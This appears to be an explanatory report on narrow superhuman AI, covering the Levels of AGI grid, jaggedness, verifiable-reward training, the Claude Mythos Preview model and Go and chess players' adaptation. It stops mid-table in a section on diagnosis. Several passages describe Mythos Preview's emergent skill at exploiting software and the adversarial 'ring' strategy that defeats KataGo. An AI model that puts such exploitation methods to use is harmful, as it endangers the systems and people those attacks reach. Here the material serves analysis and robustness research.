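# Narrow AI systems that exceed human performance: their effects on society, how to track them and how to govern them

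## What is a narrow AI system that exceeds human performance?

A narrow AI system that exceeds human performance is one that outperforms the best human experts in a single field but is ordinary or useless in most others. A famous early example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. Machines have since surpassed people at Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins, among other tasks. However, the word "narrow" covers two kinds of machine, and a claim about one may not hold for the other.

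Stockfish, a free chess engine, is a machine of the older kind. It takes a position on the board and returns a move, and no human player can compete with it on equal terms. It is still improving. Stockfish's developers report that version 19, released in September 2026, wins more than three times as many pairs of games as it loses against version 18. It has no abilities outside chess and cannot read even a sentence about the game.

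Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text and computer code. The company Anthropic announced it in April 2026, and it became famous for one skill, finding and exploiting flaws in software. Yet Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a scheme to use the model for defence, describes it as "general-purpose". The company's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), adds that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to break into software, and that the skill emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

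An AI system can be narrow in the range of tasks it can do or in the range of tasks at which it stands out. A *specialist system*, such as Stockfish, is an AI system built for one task or family of tasks, so it is narrow in the first sense. A *general-purpose model*, such as Mythos Preview, learns from broad data and can do many tasks. Mythos Preview is narrow only in the second sense. Either kind of system may have a *narrow superhuman ability*, which means it performs better than the best human experts in one field.

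This difference makes some abilities harder to anticipate than others. More training makes a chess engine better at chess, so its developers know in advance what it will be good at. When Anthropic's engineers improved a model's general skills, the model also gained an ability to attack software. Improving general skills could also produce an exceptional ability in a field that nobody had thought to test.

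### General intelligence and superintelligence

Most writing on the subject uses "narrow AI" to mean specialist systems. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines it as AI trained for a specific task or family of tasks. Its examples include chess programs and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

Narrow AI is usually contrasted with artificial general intelligence (AGI), but definitions of AGI differ in how broad and how strong a system's abilities must be. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Hendrycks and colleagues, as reported in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Keep the Future Human* reserves "full" AGI for a system at or above top expert level in essentially all cognitive tasks, a standard that no individual person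 meets. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's chatbots were already AGI, because they considered generality the defining property. A reasonable default between these extremes is AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive tasks.

Superintelligence is a stronger term, which the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, trace to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. They also quote Nick Bostrom's later definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Some writers use the term without requiring that breadth. In *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, the commentator Romero (2026) called Mythos Preview a "narrow superintelligence", meaning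 that it is superhuman at a single thing. The phrase conveys why people were alarmed, but Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and most readers associate "narrow" with chess engines.

### The Levels of AGI grid

The most widely used attempt to organize these terms came from Google DeepMind researchers. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and proposed a grid called "Levels of AGI". Its rows give performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. Its columns give generality, which is either narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills). The examples below are listed as they were placed in 2023.

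| Level | Performance required | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; language models on some tasks | none yet |
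| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, the game-playing program AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet |

Above Level 1, the comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill, so the group for a test of English writing would exclude people who are not fluent in English. A general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks. It may reach higher levels on some tasks, and Morris and colleagues recommended that developers publish the mix of levels in each model's documentation.

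Language models appear in the grid twice. In 2023, they were at Level 1 in the general column for their overall performance and at Level 2 in the narrow column for short essays and simple code. Mythos Preview would also need two entries. Its narrow entry for finding software flaws would be high but arguably not at the top, because Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that AI models could surpass "all but the most skilled humans", which is closer to the 99th percentile than to 100%.

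The grid's two columns are also a crude measure of breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give generality its own set of levels, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their complaint that the grid treats generality as binary. The grid has no column for a system that can handle all of organic chemistry, which is broader than a chess engine but much narrower than a chatbot.

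### What "outperforms 100% of humans" leaves open

The top row's meaning depends on several choices that the grid does not specify, although the row looks like the most exact of the six.

One question is whether the machine must be better than people on average or every time. Deep Blue lost a game to Kasparov in the match it won, and AlphaGo lost one of its five games against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Morris and colleagues place both systems at Level 4, which suggests that winning a match isn't enough for Level 5. But they call their placements approximate and don't say how many losses are too many.

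Reliability matters more in some uses than in others. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. That success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again, but a hospital could not accept it from a system that reads scans.

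Speed also affects the comparison. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, could play level with the human world champion while using a thousandth of the champion's thinking time, or 3.6 seconds for every hour. Whether the engine was equal to the champion or far above therefore depended on how much thinking time each had.

Cost is just as hard to measure. Carlini and colleagues report that the run in which Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $50. But that run was one of about a thousand, which together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the larger figure is fairer to compare with a human expert's fee.

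The comparison also depends on what tools the person may use. Morris and colleagues leave open whether human competitors should have tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may vary with the task. They note that the informative comparison for a self-driving car is with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the realistic alternative. In a rare direct test in chess, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked fifth in the world, played two games against Stockfish in 2014 with the help of an older engine, and still lost that half of the match by 1.5 points to 0.5. In other fields, an expert with good software may be much harder to beat than an expert alone.

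Even the data on human performance needed for the comparison is often missing. Chess has ratings and championships that identify the best players, so beating them is good evidence that a system can beat everyone. Few other fields have anything similar. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later framework that builds on the grid, finds that existing tests of general ability lack robust comparisons with human performance. A claim that a system is superhuman therefore depends on the quality of its human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task.

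### Jaggedness and the single scale

Researchers call a model *jagged* when it does expert work on one task but fails at another that most people find easy. Because people's abilities are also uneven, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares models with the pattern usual in people, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as a typical human population would count as smooth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did not fit that pattern, scoring far above the average contestant in a mathematics competition and well below the average person on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above average on both.

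Meredith Ringel Morris was the lead author of both the 2023 grid and the later paper, which changes how to read the grid. In the later paper, a general model's level is its *capability floor*, the standard it reaches even on the tasks it does worst, and its exceptional abilities are spikes above that floor. On this reading, Mythos Preview has a fairly high floor and one conspicuous spike.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that AI systems and people can be ranked on a single line of intelligence. People who discuss AI progress often assume what the two call a linear model of intelligence, which puts narrow AI below people, AGI level with them and superintelligence above.

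They also question the use of human performance as a yardstick. People treated mastery of chess as a peak of intellect until machines achieved it, then stopped counting it. The yardstick also favours whatever humans do well. Humans pick up language easily but have tiny working memories, so a machine will score better on a test designed around human strengths if it resembles us.

The more serious argument against a single intelligence score concerns how to weight different tasks. Someone could list every type of mental task, decide how much each should count, and add up a system's results to get an intelligence of 3.56. Someone else could use an equally sensible list with different weights and get a very different number, and no fact would show which was right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the reply that a single underlying capacity might explain performance on all tasks, as many psychologists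 believe it does in people. They argue that scores on IQ-style puzzles go together with other abilities, at best, only in humans. Language models already score above the human average on such tests without having the other abilities that a high score would suggest in a person.

They conclude that intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, that it has a huge number of dimensions, and that every intelligence is narrow in some respects. They propose dropping the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They describe AI as "strange intelligence" that is likely to combine superhuman and subhuman performance even within one field.

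The weights argument is a sound objection to any single score for intelligence. It is a weaker objection to the narrow column of the grid, because comparing Stockfish with chess players does not require weighing chess against poetry. It is a more serious problem for the general column, where a rating depends on performance over "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled which tasks belong on the list or what share of them a system must pass. The capability floor has the same weakness, since adding one task that a system does badly can lower it.

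If one system beats another at every task on every reasonable list, it comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense comes close to this, so the concept makes sense even if intelligence has no scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider such a system unlikely but not impossible to describe, and they grant that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric". Terms like "narrow" and "superintelligence" therefore remain usable for clear cases. But failing at a very simple task doesn't show that a model is weak everywhere, and we can't assume that a machine must match people in general before it surpasses them at something important.

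### Ability, deployment and effect

A system's place in the grid describes its *ability*, which is what it can do under test conditions. The grid does not cover deployment or effect. *Deployment* is who can use the system, through what interface and with what permissions. *Effect* is what changes in the world as a result. Morris and colleagues defined their levels by potential because requiring real-world use would bring legal and social obstacles into a measure they meant to be technical.

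Test results can overstate how well a system performs for most users. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert but thought it might be only Competent in practice, since most people could not write the prompts that produced its best work. Tests can also be easier than real conditions. Mythos Preview succeeded on the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, but the institute points out that these had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

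Wide deployment does not guarantee a large effect either. Anyone can download Stockfish, which is far stronger than any human player, but its influence has stayed mostly within chess. Anthropic, by contrast, withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 and gave it to a group of large technology and finance companies, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations. In October the company opened a programme with three tiers of access for security professionals who qualify. By the April announcement the model had found thousands of serious flaws, but Carlini and colleagues report that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had identified. People still had to check the rest and write fixes.

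## Why do machines pass people in some fields long before others?

Machines tend to pass people first in fields where a computer can check the answer. A chess program can learn from the result of every game, and a coding model can learn from whether its program passes a test. Automatic checking explains much, but not all, of why AI is better at some tasks than others. It also doesn't show whether the systems that pass people will be specialist or general-purpose.

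### Learning from checked attempts

A system that only imitates people has trouble becoming better than they are. If it trains on grandmasters' games, a move counts as correct when it matches the grandmaster's, so a better move counts as an error. A *verifiable reward*, which is a training signal that a computer can check automatically, removes that limit. Training with one is a loop of four steps:

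1. The system attempts a task many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A coding model might write 16 versions of the same program.
2. A computer checks each attempt. It runs each program against a set of tests and scores it 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
3. The training algorithm updates the system's parameters, making attempts that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.
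4. The system tries again, and developers give it harder tasks as it improves.

In the simplest version, each attempt changes the parameters in proportion to (r − r̄) ∇log p, where r is the attempt's score, r̄ is the average score, and p is the probability that the system would produce that attempt. The term ∇log p gives the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability fastest. If 4 of the 16 programs pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing program has a weight of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25.

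None of these steps needs a person who can do the task. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts can learn from that one success until it solves the problem reliably, and it can then start to solve harder problems. But it has to succeed occasionally, because if all 16 programs fail, every score equals the average and the model doesn't change. This is one reason developers usually start with human examples and add the loop later.

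In games, a system can play against itself and learn from the result, because one side usually wins. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules and self-play alone. After three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

Business strategy has no equivalent of software tests. A company that enters a new market may wait five years to learn whether it was right, and it can't rerun those years with a different plan to separate good judgement from luck. Developers could ask experts to grade proposed strategies, but the system would then learn what experts approve of and have little means of surpassing them. Software tests are also imperfect, since a program can pass them all and still be wrong, but they take little time and computing power, and developers can run them millions of times to train a model.

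### Toner's four sources of unevenness

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, describes four sources of unevenness in AI in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. The first is how easily results can be checked, which she credits for the rapid progress in mathematics and coding. Her examples of tasks without a good reward signal include planning an event and arranging children's summer camps, neither of which is especially intellectual.

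Toner next points to whether someone can put a task's context into text. A codebase is ideal because it is already text that a user can paste into a model. She contrasts this with managing a research centre's finances, where a colleague of hers has to use several awkward university portals, recognise outdated guidance, and know whom to ask for an exception.

Adversaries also matter. Scientists who use AI in their own laboratory all want it to work. But people may try to trick a customer-service agent on the open web, and an enemy has a strong incentive to trick a military system.

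The last source is physical work, which is part of many jobs that look purely mental. Robots can already run some materials research that consists of mixing powders or liquids and measuring the result. Toner's husband is a chemist whose experiments depend on building parts, finding out why they don't fit and rebuilding them. She doubts that an AI system without hands-on experience could advise him as well as a senior scientist with decades in the lab.

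Of the four factors, ease of checking best explains how machines surpass the best people, while the others mainly explain why machines fail to do a whole job. Hacking suits machines on nearly all four. Code is text, an attempted break-in either works or doesn't, and the work needs no hands. Adversaries hinder an attacker less than they hinder a system under attack, although an alert defender can still make the attacker's job harder.

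Toner doesn't regard any of these barriers as permanent. She thinks AI's abilities could remain uneven even if AI eventually surpasses people at most or all things, and that severe disruption could come before then. She argues that the order in which abilities arrive will affect who gains and who loses.

### The case for specialists

If machines excel where developers can aim them at a clear target, it may be best to build one machine for each target. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, argue for something close to this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They want the field to replace AGI as its goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by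 how fast it learns new skills.

One explanation is that human intelligence is itself specialized. On this view, evolution shaped people for a limited set of tasks, and their intelligence feels general to them because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen, for example, seems brilliant at chess only because other humans are so bad at it, and a program on an ordinary computer can play far better.

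Their argument for specialists has a mathematical part, a part about training and a historical example.

The mathematical part is the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It shows that any two search algorithms do equally well when their results are averaged over every possible problem. In symbols:

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two algorithms, and d is the sequence of scores that an algorithm finds in m trials. The sum runs over every function f that assigns a score to each candidate solution. The theorem assumes that the sets of candidates and scores are finite, that no algorithm tries the same candidate twice, and that every function counts equally. It does not account for how much computation the algorithms use.

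If every function counts equally, no method of prediction can beat any other, because there is no pattern to find. For example, if three closed boxes each hold a 0 or a 1 and all eight combinations are equally likely, someone who opens two boxes and finds a 1 in both has learned nothing about the third.

The tasks people care about do have patterns. Proteins with similar sequences usually fold into similar shapes, and a program that works on 99 varied inputs will probably work on the hundredth. The theorem also doesn't favor specialists, which do no better than blind search over all possible problems. It does support the more modest conclusion, which Goldfeder and colleagues also draw, that an algorithm succeeds by making assumptions that fit its problems. But one set of assumptions may fit a single task or thousands of related ones, and the theorem doesn't show which.

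Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This is a good objection to a machine that can do literally everything, but it is weaker against a model with a long, finite list of tasks, especially if practice at one task improves performance on another.

Training a model on one task sometimes makes it worse at another, which researchers call *negative transfer*. The model may not have enough capacity for both tasks, or the tasks may require opposite changes to the same parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. So the effect has to be measured case by case. They also point out that some large models send each query to a specialized subset of their parameters, and count this as specialization inside the model. This makes their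 view harder to test, because a general-purpose model that beat every specialist could still count as a collection of specialists.

AlphaFold is the best example Goldfeder and colleagues give. Its developers designed and trained the network for one scientific task, predicting protein structures, and it set a new standard of accuracy. Goldfeder and colleagues think it unlikely that a system that had to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would match a specialist at either. They accept that methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge, but they expect a system with ample computing power to predict protein structures better if it concentrates on that task.

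Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, replied to LeCun's argument in December 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he said LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is the ability to act well in every computable environment. Hassabis considers brains "extremely general" because they can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough time or memory, so they handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

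Hassabis and his critics can both be right, because he is describing what a brain could learn without practical limits and they mean what it learns with them. Neither point shows whether one artificial system can master mathematics, biology and programming at once, which depends on how closely such fields are related and how much computing power the system has.

The argument for specialist systems usually assumes that they have the same resources as general ones. An older forum essay, *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, put the case as a bet that a thousand narrow networks would outperform one general system with the same data, computing power and memory. In practice the resources are rarely the same. A company can spread the cost of a general-purpose model over millions of customers, so it can spend far more than the makers of a protein model. A specialist might win with the same budget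 and still lose to a general-purpose model with a much larger one.

### From specialist provers to general-purpose models

Mathematics has moved quickly from specialist systems to general-purpose ones. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two specialist systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof had learned by writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and training on those that passed. But people had to translate the contest problems into formal language, and the system needed up to three days for some of them.

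A year later, general-purpose language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 contest, enough for a gold medal. They worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's general-purpose model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to the newsletter Understanding AI ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", November 2026). The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was one of the most famous questions in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the language's community certified it as correct the day after its release ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

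This record is evidence against the prediction that specialized systems will stay ahead, at least in a field where the work is text and easy to check. But it doesn't compare the two kinds of system at equal cost. The general-purpose model also had help from Alpöge, who guided the approach for much of the way, and from Lean, a specialized tool (though not an AI system) that made it possible to trust a proof too long for anyone to read.

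### Protein design

Specialist systems still do part of the work in protein design, where OpenAI followed a path similar to the one in mathematics. The company earlier trained a specialist model, GPT-4b micro, on protein data for a project it describes in *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*. On November 24, 2026, it announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins using only reasoning and code.

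The main laboratory test was of small proteins designed to attach to a chosen target, a common first step towards a drug. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialist models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to make. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9%) bound their targets, including at least one for each of the five targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist design model from 2023, reported 19%. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough.

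A second experiment had higher success rates, but it started with proteins that already worked, which made the task easier. The models rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 new sequences (70%) bound the target. They also redesigned segments of five therapeutic antibodies, and 179 of 272 versions (66%) still bound.

The comparison changes again in computer tests. In a benchmark for designing proteins around a given structural feature, 43.7% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs succeeded, against 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The Japanese site oaoage also reports, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a result for docking, which means predicting how a small molecule fits into a protein. GPT-6.2 succeeded 93% of the time and the specialist DiffDock-L 50%.

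OpenAI listed among its own limitations, as oaoage summarizes them, that the models may have memorized some benchmark answers. The models were also weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence. DeepMind built AlphaFold for that task, so AlphaFold remains the best example in the case for specialist models.

General-purpose models can also make up for their weaknesses by running specialist software. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) describes a campaign in which Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview produced binder designs for 15 targets with the help of open-source protein models. In work like this, the general-purpose model takes over from the scientist who chooses and operates the tools, and the specialist models remain useful.

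### An ability that came with better coding

Positive transfer seems to have occurred in Mythos Preview. Training that made the model better at coding also made it better at hacking, a skill Anthropic says it did not explicitly train for.

That is plausible, because a programmer who can work out why code fails already has much of the skill needed to make it fail on purpose. But it rests on the company's own account, and the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out indirect training. Training on software tests rewards a model for tracing errors, so it may give the model a good deal of unintended practice in the same skill.

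### How much unevenness remains

General-purpose models can now do a great deal, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for their remaining weak spots by giving them questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions in each group differ only in details such as names or layout.

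The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then applied a stricter standard: a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The top five averaged 85.8% on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

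Small differences in accuracy become much larger under such a standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time.

Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models often misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects. Extra reasoning time helped little with vision. Raising Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort increased its score on the stricter measure from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision.

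People had almost the reverse pattern of difficulty. On the 315 questions from which Kelly and colleagues chose the final set, people scored highest on vision (84%) and lowest on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%). The models' accuracy ranged from 83% on vision to 98% on mathematical tasks.

The exam does not show that people are more reliable overall. One person, working alone without a calculator, correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final groups, below the best models' score on a single try. The exam did not test whether people could give 16 correct answers in a row. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, so the results exaggerate how often a model would make mistakes in ordinary use. Even so, 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were complete and still made the same sort of mistakes.

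Other researchers have found a larger gap in vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, and the best of eight models solved only 65.6% of them with three tries at each.

These failures are hard to explain by ease of checking alone. A computer can check a count of coffee mugs as easily as a sum, yet models are much better at sums. Toner's point about context may explain part of the difference, since a sum is already text, while a crowded picture loses detail when a model turns it into a form it can process.

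So far, AI performs unevenly in AI research too, though some people expect the unevenness to disappear once AI can do this research and repair its own weaknesses. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) measures how coding agents contribute to OpenAI's own work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting several hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a model after its training. Both are technical work at a computer, and the second is programming, the field in which language models have advanced fastest.

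## What happens to human skill and work when a machine becomes the better judge?

Chess and Go players have improved since machines overtook them, and both games remain popular. Results in medicine are more mixed. AI helps doctors find more cancers in breast screening, but in some other tasks a doctor with AI does worse than the AI alone. One study also suggests that doctors who routinely use AI lose some of their own skill.

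### Chess after Deep Blue

For years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a person working with a computer could outplay either one alone. In an early match of this kind, held in León, Spain, in 1998, Kasparov and the grandmaster Veselin Topalov both consulted computers during their games. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Because the computers helped both players catch mistakes, Kasparov's superior calculation no longer gave him much of an advantage.

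In 2005 a chess website held a tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing the programs, including knowing which positions to examine and how to compare the answers.

Teams of humans and chess engines still had an advantage in 2014. According to the writer Kevin Kelly, teams won 53 games and engines playing alone won 42 in an event that year that was open to both. Nakamura's loss to Stockfish in the same year doesn't contradict this, because his own engine was several years out of date. Since then, the human contribution has become hard to detect. Correspondence players may use any engine and take days over a move, yet nearly all games between the best of them now end in draws. The teams' advantage lasted well over a decade,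 though no single result marks its end.

Engines also gave every player with a laptop more accurate criticism of their moves than any human coach could offer. *Computers and chess masters* examines 11.6 million decisions by elite players and finds that decision quality rose steadily over four decades. When strong engines reached home computers in the late 1990s, quality jumped only among the youngest top players, and there was no jump when engines based on neural networks appeared in the late 2010s. Engines probably helped, but because the rise was steady, it is hard to separate their effect from that of better coaching and easier access to recorded games.

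Cheating at chess has become much easier because a phone can now outplay the world champion. In 2019 grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted using a phone in a toilet during a tournament, and the international chess federation banned him for six years. Chess sites look for cheats by comparing players' moves with an engine's choices, so playing far above one's usual level can arouse suspicion.

People kept playing chess after engines surpassed the best humans. The largest chess site, Chess.com, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Much of that growth came from the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* rather than from engines. But engines do make the game easier to watch, because broadcasts can use them to show who is winning after every move.

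### How Go players improved

Go offers a cleaner test of a machine's influence because superhuman programs arrived suddenly. Some of the best players found this demoralizing. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017 and said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and called AI an opponent that nobody could defeat.

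The difference in strength is enormous. Players' Elo ratings predict their results against each other: a player whose opponent is rated d points higher has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has exceeded an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Under the Elo formula, that 1,285-point gap means the best human would be expected to win about one game in 1,600. This is an extrapolation, because AlphaGo Zero's developers could measure its rating only by playing it against other programs.

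Professionals nevertheless began to play better. In a 2023 paper in the journal PNAS, Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate a player's chance of winning after the move actually played and after the move the program would have chosen. The less the first chance fell short of the second, the better they rated the player's decision. If the chances were 52% and 55%, for example, the shortfall was 3 percentage points.

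Shin and colleagues found that players' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried moves that nobody had recorded in the same position before, and these moves became more closely associated with good decisions. Choi and colleagues measured the improvement in a separate study, described in *Computers and chess masters*. Decision quality was fairly stable until a free program of the new type came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

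A natural experiment helps show that the programs caused the improvement. Go players serving in the South Korean army had no access to the programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

All these studies rely on a program to judge the moves, so players could raise their scores by copying the program's moves. Some clearly do. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep increase since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Copying still counts as improvement if the copied moves win more games. But players may not understand the moves they copy, and a move that is new to human play may have come from a machine.

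Some evidence suggests that people can learn ideas as well as moves from a machine. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a search for knowledge that is encoded in the chess program AlphaZero but that people don't yet have. The researchers extracted patterns from the program, found positions that illustrated them, and showed four grandmasters how AlphaZero would play those positions. The grandmasters then did better on further positions of the same kind. The study had only four participants, all among the best players in the world, so it can't show how widely the method would work.

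### Go programs that an amateur can beat

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a strategy that beats several leading Go programs, which a person should almost never beat if the ratings are right. Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors and a strong amateur player, learned to use the strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a free program far stronger than any professional.

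Pelrine and the other researchers found the strategy by training an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarding it for winning. The attacker isn't good at Go in general. It lets KataGo build a chain of stones that closes into a ring around a small group of the attacker's own stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the threat until it is too late to save the ring. The attack could still win when KataGo was given more time and searched up to 10 million positions for each move.

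KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tests the results. An attacker retrained against the December 2023 version won 65% of games. The chief developer then added positions from that attack, but a further attacker, which used a larger ring, still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was searching 65,536 positions per move. Switching to a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, did not fix the problem. The training had some effect, since the later attacks won less often than the original had against an undefended program, but people can handle all these shapes easily.

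A program can therefore be superhuman on average and still have a very poor worst case. Its rating reflects its average chance of winning against the opponents it normally meets, whereas its security depends on its chance against whichever possible opponent is most likely to beat it. KataGo wins almost every game against people, but the original attack showed that a suitable opponent could nearly always beat it. Self-play may not reveal such a weakness, because a program playing itself faces only the traps it sets.

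A system's worst-case performance matters most where someone gains by finding its failures, as with the adversaries in Toner's account of jaggedness. Patients rarely have a reason to deceive the system that reads their scans, but an unusual case can still arrive by chance, and a high average score gives little information about how the system will handle it.

### Diagnosis in simulated cases

Microsoft has measured diagnostic skill in a setting closer to a doctor's work than the usual written test. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a *Science* study of MAI-DxO, a system that directs a language model through a diagnosis. The "superintelligence" in the title is limited to medicine.

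The test includes 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system begins with a short summary of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate model holds the rest of the record and reveals a finding only on request. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinical experts who propose diagnoses and decide what to ask next. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that most earlier medical systems received all the symptoms and results at once, so they never had to decide what information was worth getting.

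| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with references | Doctors without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

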